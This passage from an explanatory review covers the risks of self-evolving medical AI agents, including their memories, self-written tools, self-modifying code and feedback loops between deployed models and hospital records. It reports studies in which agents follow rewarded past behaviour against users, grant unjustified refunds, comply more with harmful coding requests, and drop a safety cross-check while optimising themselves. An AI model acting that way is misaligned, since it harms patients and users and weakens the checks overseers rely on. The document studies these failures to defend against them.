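A smaller experiment tested whether the content of the memories matters. With the memory bank frozen, the agent received either relevant entries or the same number of entries from mismatched cases. On 100 cases, the average score was 0.393 with relevant entries and 0.330 with mismatched ones. After correction, the only significant difference was that the agent ordered 0.28 more tests per case with relevant entries. Relevant entries were not significantly better than no memory on any of the nine measures. With 100 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but its results are weak evidence that the agent had learned useful medicine.

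### Loss of earlier lessons and the physicians' audit

New memories can also make an agent worse at cases it used to handle well. *MedEvoEval* measured this with backward transfer, the average change in score on earlier batches of cases after the agent has learned from later ones:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\left(A_{K,j}-A_{j,j}\right)$$

$A_{j,j}$ is the agent's score on batch $j$ right after it learns from that batch, and $A_{K,j}$ is its score on the same batch after the last of the $K$ batches. With ten batches of 50 cases, the result was −0.0087 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.017, p = 0.92), so the data are compatible with no loss.

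As with model collapse, though, errors that affect only rare patients barely change the average. If a bad rule turned 1 in every 100 scores from a perfect 1 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.01, well within the margin of error.

Two physicians also checked the automatic grader by independently assessing 80 of the agents' outputs without seeing its scores. They agreed with each other 91% of the time on whether a diagnosis was at least mostly correct. One agreed with the grader 86% of the time and the other 90%. Both physicians also gave these outputs higher average marks for diagnosis, evidence and planning when the agents had used memory, on both old and new cases. This makes it less likely that the improvement was just a quirk of the grader.

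In a separate audit, the physicians compared 50 simulated cases with the original exam questions. Both found that all 50 preserved the diagnosis, though one suspected that two cases contained invented critical information. Neither audit covered the 3,000 rules in the final bank, which could carry an error from one patient to the next.

### When past success is a bad guide

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether stored successes can lead an agent to harm people. The paper uses "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that goes wrong in unintended ways. The team wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received a history of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. A language model and a human judge assessed the answers.

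The team tested seven models. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each chose what had scored well in the past, against the interests of the user or the organisation. When the team removed the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer, so evidently the models were able to respond safely and the memory caused them not to.

The medical example closely resembles the invented rule. A user tells an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro that they have been shot, and the agent only reassures them and suggests deep breathing. Of the seven models, GPT-5 was consistently the least susceptible. Gemini was the most susceptible despite its strong general abilities, so choosing a more capable model is not a dependable defence.

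The 60% figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a clinic, because Shao and colleagues wrote the histories so that past success conflicted with the right answer. Most real histories would contain fewer such conflicts. The test also had only forty cases across four fields, and newer models may respond differently. The no-memory comparison is still strong evidence about the cause, because it used the same models and requests.

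In another experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, it answered the same ten test requests. The safety of its answers was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. This is the closest experimental parallel to the invented rule, because one rewarded mistake in the agent's stored experience was enough for it to start copying that mistake.

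A clinic could easily produce the same pattern. A frightened patient who is told that nothing is wrong may rate the consultation highly, days before anyone finds a blood clot. Because the collapse was sudden, a safety test at round 50 would not have predicted it.

### What coding results say about medicine

In the misevolution study, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing bugs and summarising the strategies that had worked. Shao and colleagues then gave it harmful coding requests. The agent refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them, although its weights were the same. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

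These percentages do not transfer to medicine, because patients rarely ask for malicious software and refusing such a request takes a different skill from suspecting a clot in an anxious young woman. The result may still be relevant, because advice about completing tasks weakened a caution that had little to do with those tasks. A doctor agent also needs cautions, such as not dismissing chest pain before an ECG. A memory full of quick, successful diagnoses might weaken them, even if no entry contained an instruction to skip the ECG.

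That is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on medical agents. Developers could test it by giving an agent the same dangerous cases with and without its memory. They should also test the agent with irrelevant memories of the same length, as *MedEvoEval* did, because a long prompt might distract the agent whatever it contains.

### Memories that go out of date

A memory can also be correct when the agent stores it and become wrong later, as in the earlier case of the replaced scanner. Suppose the old scanner produced faint spots at the edge of each image, and the agent learned to ignore them. If it keeps ignoring such spots on the new scanner, it may miss a small tumour.

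Zhu and colleagues recommend labelling each entry with the conditions under which the agent acquired it. The retrieval program could then exclude entries from the old scanner or have the agent recheck them. Without such labels, nothing distinguishes stale entries from current ones. The argument is convincing, but Zhu and colleagues don't measure how much the labels help.

A new guideline is easier to detect than a new scanner because it has a publication date. *Toward Vibe Medicine* describes a system, VIBEMed, that stores the publication date and last update of each guideline entry. It refreshes major guidelines every six months and research literature every month. When better evidence appears, it lowers the older entry's priority or marks it as outdated, and archives a summary. If two guidelines conflict, it weighs their authority, date, evidence and fit with local practice, and leaves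 conflicts it can't resolve to the clinician.

If a regulator withdraws a dangerous drug the day after a refresh, the system could keep using the old guideline for nearly six months, so urgent safety notices would need to reach it sooner. Marking the guideline as outdated may also not be enough, because VIBEMed keeps past cases in a separate part of its memory. Hundreds of cases treated under the old guideline could still serve as examples unless the system marks them too.

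Expiry dates are a less precise remedy. If every entry expires after a year, the scanner rule disappears, but so does a correct lesson about a disease that the clinic sees once every two years. It would be safer to review each entry when something changes that could make it wrong. A new scanner would trigger a review of image-reading rules, and a new guideline would do the same for treatment rules, while a description of a rare disease could stay.

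### Tools that the agent writes or borrows

Some agents write small programs and keep them for later use. Such a tool can preserve an assumption just as a stored rule can. In one demonstration by Shao and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool for finding personal information in customer records, using a fixed list of items such as names and phone numbers. It later used the tool on medical data, where the tool missed ages and postcodes, which can help identify a patient whose name is missing. The tool worked as designed, but the agent had not checked whether the list suited medical records.

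In another test from the same study, agents worked on 25 pairs of programming tasks. The first task in each pair prompted the agent to write a tool, and the second was a similar task in which using that tool carelessly could create a security problem. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

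Agents were even worse at vetting programs from outside. When the team hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, the best of six models rejected only 7.28% of them. Explicitly telling that model to check for safety raised its rejection rate to 69.0%, but it still failed to reject nearly a third. Given these results, a hospital would be unwise to let an agent install software.

### Code that drops a safety check

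The most far-reaching scaffold change is an agent rewriting its own control code. Zhu and colleagues describe a pathology agent that accidentally removes a cross-checking step while optimising itself. Its reports remain complete and well written, but the agent no longer catches a serious misclassification that the step would have exposed. Even a careful reader, who might question a false sentence, can't tell from the report that a check is missing.

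Ordinary performance tests can encourage this. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds and changes the result in 1 of every 500 cases. If the agent tests a version without the check on 200 randomly chosen cases, there is a 67% chance that none of them needs it:

$$0.998^{200} \approx 0.67$$

The new version then looks equally accurate and 20 seconds faster, so the agent keeps it. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same problem applies to any check that guards against rare errors.

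Shao and colleagues report a related failure in which a program optimised a coding agent's workflow by keeping the changes that improved its performance. The final workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones. Someone reading the new code could have missed this, since every step was reasonable. Adding a safety instruction to the combining step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

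Zhu and colleagues propose running a fixed set of tests on every code change and keeping earlier versions so that engineers can undo changes. They also suggest rules that no update may break, such as requiring a stated reason whenever a finding is removed from a report. These rules protect patients only if the agent cannot edit them or the program that enforces them.

VIBEMed can write new functions for itself when a user asks. It runs the code in isolation, tests it, lists the data the code can access and the risks it may create, and waits for the user's confirmation. These are sensible controls, but by default the same language model writes both the code and its tests. If the model assumes that a patient's weight is in kilograms when the hospital records it in pounds, the dose calculator and its test can contain the same mistake, and the user would see a program that had passed every test.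 Checking the calculator against a few doses worked out by an independent pharmacist would be much more likely to catch the mistake.

### What labels, instructions and physicians can catch

The easiest remedy for bad memories is to give the agent an instruction about how to use them. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat stored experiences as references rather than rules and to decide independently. In the 40 cases and similar tests of past success, the average rate of unsafe answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The instruction is worth including, but an agent that still gives unsafe answers in about half of such cases needs stronger protection.

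Source labels let engineers trace an error. For the false reassurance rule, a useful label would identify the student's case, the grader that approved it, and whether anyone had confirmed a real patient's outcome. Each later entry should also record which memories the agent was using at the time. An engineer could then find the 200 cases that came from the rule and remove or recheck them along with it. *MedEvoEval* keeps the retrieved entries in its logs, which makes such tracing possible in principle. But a label cannot establish that a rule is true.

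Automatic screening has a similar limit. The memory design in *Self-Evolving Agent Engineering for Healthcare* scans new entries for malicious instructions and for attempts to leak private data. An entry such as "If young and anxious, reassure" would pass because it contains neither.

A physician would probably reject that rule at a glance, so reviewing stored rules is one of the most promising remedies. But the number of rules makes review slow. The agent in *MedEvoEval* accumulated 3,000 rules from 1,500 consultations. Reading them at one minute each would take a physician 50 hours, and checking them against the evidence would take longer. A hospital could start with rules that tell the agent to skip a test, send a patient home or stop asking questions, because following such a rule can keep its failures from being discovered. It could also hold back new rules of this kind until someone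 had approved them.

Physicians would still miss some errors. A rule with a slightly wrong blood-test threshold may look plausible, and a sound rule can do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong patient. Reviewers therefore need to see both the rule's wording and examples of how the agent has used it.

### How MedZERO chooses what to keep

*MedZERO* is designed to control memory automatically. One agent, the Examiner, writes medical questions with possible answers and related facts. Another, the Reasoner, answers the questions using stored facts and web searches. Training also changes both agents' weights, whereas the agents above have frozen weights.

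While the Examiner is training, its facts go into a temporary store, which the program discards when this stage ends. The Reasoner can't use a fact from the same batch of questions, so a new claim can't serve as evidence for itself. The trained Examiner then writes new questions and facts, and the Reasoner answers each question nine times. If between 30% and 80% of its valid answers agree, the program keeps the question and adds the related facts to the permanent store.

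The team compared four ways of choosing permanent facts, using the average of five scores on medical question sets.

| Facts kept permanently | Number of facts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.48% |
| Random selection | 2,599 | 22.71% |
| All candidates | 5,014 | 29.83% |
| Selected by agreement | 2,599 | 33.46% |

Selecting facts by agreement gave the best score while storing about half as many facts as keeping everything. This is good evidence that what a system stores matters more than how much. But the table doesn't show that the selected facts were more often true. A random half should contain about the same share of false facts as the full set, yet the random half scored worse than storing nothing and the full set scored better. Something other than the share of false facts must have affected the scores, such as which topics the facts covered or chance variation between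 runs.

As with majority voting, a false claim can pass the agreement filter, because the filter measures how difficult the question is for the Reasoner and never checks the claim. Suppose a question about a breathless young woman comes with the false claim that clots do not occur in young people. If six of nine answers recommend reassurance, agreement is 67% and the program stores the claim. It would also store the claim if six of nine recommended a scan. Each round adds facts to the permanent store and removes none, so a false one stays there. *MedZERO* warns that mistakes can still accumulate and that nobody should use the system for diagnosis or treatment.

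### What VIBEMed has tested

VIBEMed gives more weight to patient outcomes. It counts a case as a success only if clinicians adopted more than 80% of its advice and the patient did well, and as a failure if clinicians rejected more than half of it or an adverse event occurred. Memory changes take effect after each completed consultation, and staff can reverse them immediately once someone notices a bad entry.

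The published experiments do not test these memory controls. In one experiment, the team planted a diagnostic error in each of 30 cases written by a language model. VIBEMed's diagnostic and treatment agents together scored 39.20 out of 40, and a single model scored 35.13, as judged by another language model. This suggests that a second agent can help catch an error within a case, but none of the planted errors came from memory.

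The other experiment trained the weights of a small model on treatment cases. Its treatment planning score rose from 21.6 to 25.5, but its diagnosis score fell from 26.7 to 24.7 and its risk assessment score fell from 38.8 to 35.8. *Toward Vibe Medicine* acknowledges that the team has not systematically assessed its safety mechanisms.

Developers could test these controls by planting the rule "if young and anxious, reassure" in a doctor agent's memory and running the agent on simulated patients, including young people with blood clots. They could then count how many patients the agent wrongly reassured before each control detected the rule, and check whether the rule returned after they deleted it.

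## How a deployed system distorts the records it learns from

A doctor agent working in a hospital gets new records of real patients, which a simulation can't provide. But its advice affects who gets a scan, who gets treatment and sometimes who survives, and the next version learns from the resulting records. Most research on this problem concerns risk models, programs that estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as death, and none of the studies below tested a doctor agent. An agent probably has more ways to distort the records than a risk model does, because it also chooses the tests and writes the notes.

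### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to decide who may have extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. ECMO takes a lot of resources and often causes complications, so the hospital offers it only to patients with a predicted survival of at least 10%. The model, trained on records from 2015 to 2020, predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. In 2025 the hospital retrains the model on the latest five years of records, in which no such patient received ECMO, and the estimate for these patients falls to 0%.

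The original 9% was already a poor guide because it averaged over whatever care earlier patients had received. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of them had ECMO and 18% of those survived, while everyone else died. Overall survival would still be 9%, but the decision should depend on the 18%, which is well above the cut-off. Once the hospital stops offering ECMO to this group, its new records include only patients who went without it. If engineers later improve the machine so that it would save 30% of the group, those records will not show the improvement.

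Some patients below the cut-off would have died even with ECMO. Their records look the same as those of patients whom ECMO would have saved, because both show a low estimate, no ECMO, and death. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about, and argues that both interfere with learning.

Challen, Denny and colleagues gave an early warning about this problem in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019). Their example was cancer patients who receive palliative instead of curative treatment because a system predicts they will do badly. They thought the danger was greatest in systems that update very often or learn continuously, a group that includes most designs for self-evolving medical AI.

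### Accuracy can rise while care gets worse

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such harm doesn't always lower the model's accuracy, so a hospital that monitors accuracy might not notice it. They measure accuracy with the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

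In their example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are predicted to live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from the patients it would help more.

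In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it. When everyone has radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.60. After the hospital adopts the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups.

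Whether a rising AUC is good news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom the model selects:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Hospital used to treat nobody | Hospital used to treat everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at highest risk of a bad outcome | A rising AUC means harm | A rising AUC means benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | A rising AUC means benefit | A rising AUC means harm |

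A falling AUC has the opposite meaning in each cell. A hospital that reacts to accuracy alone could therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a helpful one. The proof covers a simple setting in which the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, the old policy was the same for everyone, and nobody retrains the model. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

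Calibration is more revealing. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. The same paper proves that a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it where treatment makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive, but only 20% now do. That gap is a warning, but retraining removes it because the new model predicts 20% survival and 20% survive. A system that recalibrates itself every night could remove the warning before anyone sees it.

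### Predictions that fail because doctors act on them

Effective treatment can also cause the next version of a model to underestimate risk. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain infection would die without an intensive treatment, and the treatment halves that number. The first model correctly estimates the risk of death at 40%. The hospital treats anyone with a risk of at least 30%, so all of these patients get the treatment and 20 in 100 die. The model retrained on their records estimates the risk at 20%, which is below the threshold. The hospital therefore stops giving these patients the treatment, and the death rate returns to 40 in 100.

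Let $r_0$ be the risk without treatment, $e$ the share of deaths that treatment prevents, $\tau$ the threshold, and $r_t$ the risk that the model has learned by round $t$. If each version learns only from the latest patients, then:

$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} r_0(1-e) & \text{if } r_t \ge \tau \\ r_0 & \text{if } r_t < \tau \end{cases}$$

The treatment switches on and off indefinitely whenever $r_0(1-e) < \tau \le r_0$, a condition that holds here. On average, 30 in 100 patients die instead of 20. Keeping the old data helps against model collapse but does little to prevent this switching. If the model learns from all patients so far, the treatment continues for one extra round before the pooled risk falls to about 27% and the switching begins.

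*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives a general causal account of the same error. When an existing score prompts treatment, it affects the outcome, so a replacement fitted to those outcomes without accounting for that effect will be miscalibrated.

Even when a model isn't retrained, its correct warnings can look wrong because doctors act on them. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure doesn't fall, and the warning appears to have been a false alarm. The models that prompt the most effective treatment may therefore seem the least accurate, and clinicians may stop trusting them.

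### Patients whom nobody tests

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) use the term "label inversion" for a recorded outcome that changes because of a model. They argue that diagnostic models are immune to it, since no later treatment can change whether a patient had a disease when the model examined the data. That is true of the disease itself, but a model can still affect the recorded diagnosis, which depends on whether anyone ordered the test.

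In the invented clinic, an agent that scans only the 50 patients with textbook symptoms finds 10 of the 20 clots. The other 10 are among the 950 patients it doesn't scan. Unless a patient with a missed clot comes back to the same clinic, the files will list all 950 as having no clot. The agent's sensitivity calculated from those files would be 100%, even though it found only half the clots.

The recorded rate of clots among patients with features $x$ is:

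$$P(\text{recorded clot} \mid x) = s(x)\,r(x)$$

Here $r(x)$ is the true rate and $s(x)$ is the share of these patients who get a scan. The formula assumes that scans are accurate and that, among patients with the same features, those with a clot are no more likely to be scanned than those without. When $s(x)$ is zero, the recorded rate is zero whatever the true rate is. A model trained on such records learns that patients without textbook symptoms don't have clots, which makes it even less likely to scan them. The error becomes entrenched much as a false rule does in an agent's memory, but the false evidence is now in the hospital's own records, where other systems will also learn from it.

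*Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) measures this kind of error as the true rate minus the recorded rate within a group. The paper defines it for groups such as those based on race or gender, but the same subtraction works for the 950 unscanned patients. Their true rate is 10 in 950, or 1.05%, and their recorded rate is 0%. The bias is therefore only 1.05 percentage points, even though those 10 clots are half of the clinic's total.

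The loop can also start from a small difference between groups. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier proof that if a city sends police to each area in proportion to the crime they discover there, all the police eventually end up in the area that started with slightly more crime. The same could happen with scans. Suppose, again with invented rates, that two equally large groups of patients have clot rates of 3% and 2%, and a hospital divides its scans between them in proportion to the clots found in the previous round. If the split starts even, the ratio of the first group's scans to the second's grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds, the first group gets about 98% of the scans, although the second has two-fifths of the clots.

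### Simulated updates

Vaid and colleagues simulated what happens when a hospital keeps retraining a model on patients whose outcomes the model has affected. They used about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and the MIMIC-IV database. To test retraining, they divided the MIMIC-IV data into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death after admission to intensive care. They simulated its use in the next period by changing some recorded deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on a correct warning and saved the patient. They then retrained the model on data that included the changed outcomes, and repeated this through the remaining periods.

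The researchers set every version of the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm. When only 5% of correct warnings saved a life, one retraining reduced specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, one retraining reduced specificity by 9% to 39% of its original value.

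The drop to 0.27 is the most dramatic result, but specificity fluctuated a lot between periods even when the model had no influence, so the average over all the updates is more dependable. That average fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings saved a life, and to 0.41 when half did. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, that means 520 or 590 false alarms instead of 400. The simulation also assumed some neglect by turning 1% of correct all-clear predictions into deaths, which could change many outcomes because most patients survive. According to the preprint, retraining damaged the model even with little or no neglect, but the main figures include neglect.

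Distorted records can also harm a new model trained on them. In a second test, the team simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a separate model to predict death. When 5% of the correct kidney warnings prevented the injury, 18 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data became survivals, and the new model's specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63. When half of the correct warnings did, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity was 0.54. Replacing a hospital's doctor agent with a competitor's would therefore not remove the distortion if the competitor trains on the same records.

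Running two models at once caused a different problem, because acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition and can make the other prediction outdated. When clinicians acted on 75% of correct warnings, the share of predictions that were both correct and still valid fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death.

Vaid's team changed outcomes mainly where the model was right. Adam and colleagues studied how a model's mistakes can enter the records as correct predictions, which they call error amplification. In their example, a model mistakenly predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, so clinicians switch the patient to palliative care and the patient dies.

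Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die anyway, and the model flags 80 of them along with 180 of the 900 who would have lived. If every flagged patient receives palliative care and dies, the records show 280 deaths. The model appears to have been right about all 260 patients it flagged, when it was right about 80. My numbers here would be too pessimistic for most hospitals,

 since doctors would overrule many of the mistakes. If only 5% of the wrongly flagged patients died as a result, there would be 9 extra deaths, which is still a disaster but a much weaker distortion of the records.

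The main experiments assume the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death. The team trained small neural networks on MIMIC-IV to predict death within 48 hours, updated them with each year's data and tested them on the following year. With false alarms for 20% of survivors, the network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than a simple logistic regression because it was better at fitting the false deaths. At 10%, the difference was unclear. Updating more often did little extra damage if the original data stayed in the training set, but did more if old data was dropped. The evidence for this last difference is clearest in the team's tests on income data rather than patient data.

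Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. Their criticism also applies to this worst case when a doctor makes the final decision, but less so when an agent acts on its own.

A silent trial, in which a model makes predictions that clinicians never see, can't detect error amplification because the predictions don't affect patient care. It can show that the first version predicts well, but not what later versions will learn once doctors act on its predictions.

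### What hospitals have measured

The CHARTwatch model has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to find out how often an alert changed a patient's outcome. Clinicians classed 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. The team's observations most closely matched a simulation in which 10% of alerts about at-risk patients prevented the bad outcome.

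In a simulation with assumptions based on this review, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the changes added up over time. These changes are much smaller than the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 in the Vaid simulation. The result deserves more weight for a hospital like St. Michael's because the assumptions behind it come from a working system. But the retraining was simulated, and the review covered only 100 alerts from one hospital. The review measured how much the alerts contaminated the data but did not measure whether retraining harmed patients.

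Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, show how ambiguous real monitoring data can be. From January 2018 to March 2022, they followed a model that predicts 30-day readmissions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the final year of that period, readmissions may have started to fall below the predicted number. Care may have improved, the model may have become less accurate, or patients may have gone to other hospitals, whose readmissions the data would miss.

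None of these studies documents a patient harmed by a model retrained on records that its own earlier predictions had influenced. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) noted that such feedback loops had been seen in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Later evidence consists of proofs that the harm is possible, simulations of its size, and a few measurements from working hospitals. The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance, because when a wrong prediction of death contributes to a patient's death, the prediction appears correct in the records.

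### Recording what the system influenced

The simplest response is to record which patients the system affected, so that retraining can account for its effects. Without this record, those effects cannot be corrected later. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid recommends tracking these patients promptly.

Recording which patients' care the model influenced isn't enough to correct the distortion, though. Vaid's team tried marking those patients in the data and tried excluding them. These steps mostly restored one measure of accuracy, but not specificity, when the team retrained the model that predicts death. They made no noticeable difference when the team trained a new model after heavy use of the kidney model.

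Leaving patients out of the data also creates problems. Colacci and colleagues removed patients who had received an alert but had not deteriorated, since the alert might have saved them, and found that this may reduce the contamination. However, if 20 of the 100 patients with the infection die despite treatment, removing the 80 survivors raises the recorded risk from 20% to 100%. Other data would dilute this error, but the estimate would still be too high. Adam and colleagues got their best results on MIMIC-IV by removing everyone the model had flagged, regardless of outcome. This avoids that bias but discards the records of the patients at highest risk, which would be the most useful for training the next version.

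Software can't easily pick out just the corrupted records. Adam and colleagues tested three methods for finding them in data on incomes and credit risk. None did well, and on the credit data none beat random guessing. False labels scattered at random are easier to detect than false labels that follow the model's own pattern.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving influenced outcomes less weight instead of removing them, and accepts that the system would then have less data to learn from. It also suggests looking for patients who were treated despite a poor prediction. Their outcomes could show that ECMO works after a stem-cell transplant. But doctors may have overruled the prediction because these patients looked stronger than the rest. If so, their survival would overstate the benefit for everyone else.

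### Causal models

An ordinary risk model estimates $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, the chance of an outcome in patients with features $x$ under whatever care they received. A causal model estimates $P(Y_1=1 \mid x)$ and $P(Y_0=1 \mid x)$, the chances of that outcome if doctors treat these patients and if they don't. Balcarcel and colleagues call this prediction under intervention. In the infection example, the model would estimate the risk at 40% without treatment and 20% with it, so the hospital would have no reason to withdraw the treatment.

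The difficulty is getting these two numbers from ordinary records. Suppose doctors treat mostly the sicker patients, again with invented numbers:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths with treatment | Untreated | Deaths without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severe | 80 | 24 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 mild | 20 | 2 | 80 | 16 |
| All 200 | 100 | 26 | 100 | 28 |

The totals make the treatment look almost useless, with 26% dying with it and 28% without. Yet within each row it halves the risk. Inverse probability weighting corrects the totals by dividing each count by the chance that such a patient received that care:

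$$\frac{24/0.8 + 2/0.2}{200} = 20\% \qquad \frac{12/0.2 + 16/0.8}{200} = 40\%$$

The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors judged severity by how ill a patient looked and never wrote it down, nobody could split the table into rows by severity, leaving only the misleading totals. This is less of a problem for an agent's decisions, because a developer can log exactly what information the agent used. But the log won't include a doctor's reasons for overruling the agent.

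The correction also requires that some patients of each kind were treated and some were not. If an agent treats every severe patient, the second calculation divides by zero because there are no untreated severe patients. Strict thresholds make an agent predictable, but they also remove the comparisons it could learn from. More elaborate methods can extrapolate from milder patients or older records, but the answer then depends on an assumption. Likewise, if none of 950 patients had a scan, no weighting can recover how many of them had clots.

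Balcarcel and colleagues are optimistic that causal models can prevent feedback loops, but acknowledge that these models ideally need data from randomised trials and otherwise depend on strong assumptions. Causal models are still the better choice for an agent that recommends treatment, because they at least estimate the treatment's effect, which is what a recommendation should be based on.

### Patients whom the system does not influence

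A hospital could instead randomly choose some patients to be treated without the system's advice. The system might still make predictions about them, but nobody would see or act on those predictions. Because these patients are chosen at random, their outcomes show what happens without the system, and the next version can learn from them.

In the infection example, about 40% of the group would die if doctors working without the model did not give the treatment. The retrained model would then learn the right risk and keep recommending treatment. In the ECMO example, doctors would consider some transplant patients individually, and any survivors would contradict the estimate of 0%.

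The group helps less with missing confirmation, because doctors don't scan everyone either. The hospital would also have to scan a random sample of patients who wouldn't normally be scanned, or follow them closely enough to find clots later. If 1.05% of these patients had clots, the hospital would have to scan about 280 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one. Most would receive radiation and an injection of dye with no benefit to themselves.

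Withholding the model's guidance is harder to justify ethically when the system works. To be reasonably sure that the untreated risk of 40% is above the 30% threshold, the hospital would need about 100 patients in the group, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%. About 40 of them would die, compared with 20 if the model had guided their care. The data from this group would protect future patients from a model that wrongly withdrew the treatment, but the 20 additional patients who died would not benefit.

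Withholding a system is easier to defend before anyone knows whether it helps, because its advice could just as well be harmful. In the ECMO example, patients treated without the system would be better off. Randomised trials of such systems rely on the same reasoning, though Balcarcel and colleagues note that trials can be costly, slow and sometimes unethical. Once good evidence shows that the system saves lives, a hospital would find it hard to justify withholding it from patients just to produce clean training data.

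A hospital can reduce the harm of withholding the system from a comparison group by including only patients near the treatment threshold, for whom the right decision is least certain, and by asking for their consent. It can also use records from before the system arrived, which causes no further deaths, but these records become less reliable as patients and treatments change. Neither option removes the conflict, because the more a system improves care, the more it distorts the records and the more harm a hospital does by withholding it from patients whose records could correct the distortion.

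## What it takes to verify patient outcomes

A comparison group is useful only if researchers find out what happened to the patients in it. They have to choose an outcome that matters to patients, follow up every patient, and have qualified people judge each case without knowing what the AI advised. They also have to link each result to the decision and the software version behind it. None of the real-patient studies described below did all of this.

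### Choosing an outcome and a deadline

Patients care about outcomes such as death, a stroke, lost sight or an emergency admission. They care about a correct diagnosis mainly because it can lead to better treatment. For the breathless patients in the invented clinic, a suitable outcome might be death or a newly found clot within 90 days of the visit. The researchers should write down the outcome before they see any results, so that they can't later pick whichever one makes the system look best.

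A longer deadline captures more late harm, but it delays the answer and also includes harm unrelated to the visit, such as a clot that forms after a knee operation done two months later.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, waited only eight days to check patient outcomes when it tested AI Consult in partnership with OpenAI. AI Consult uses GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. Red marks problems that the clinician must look at before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda's staff phoned patients on the eighth day and asked whether they felt better. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could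 be due to chance.

Feeling better matters to patients, but about 96% of those in each group felt better, which left little room to show an improvement. Eight days is also too short to reveal most missed cancers.

Delay is a bigger problem for a system that keeps changing. If an agent updates itself every night and the outcome takes 90 days, the first patient's result will reflect a version of the agent that has since been updated 90 times.

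### Following up every patient

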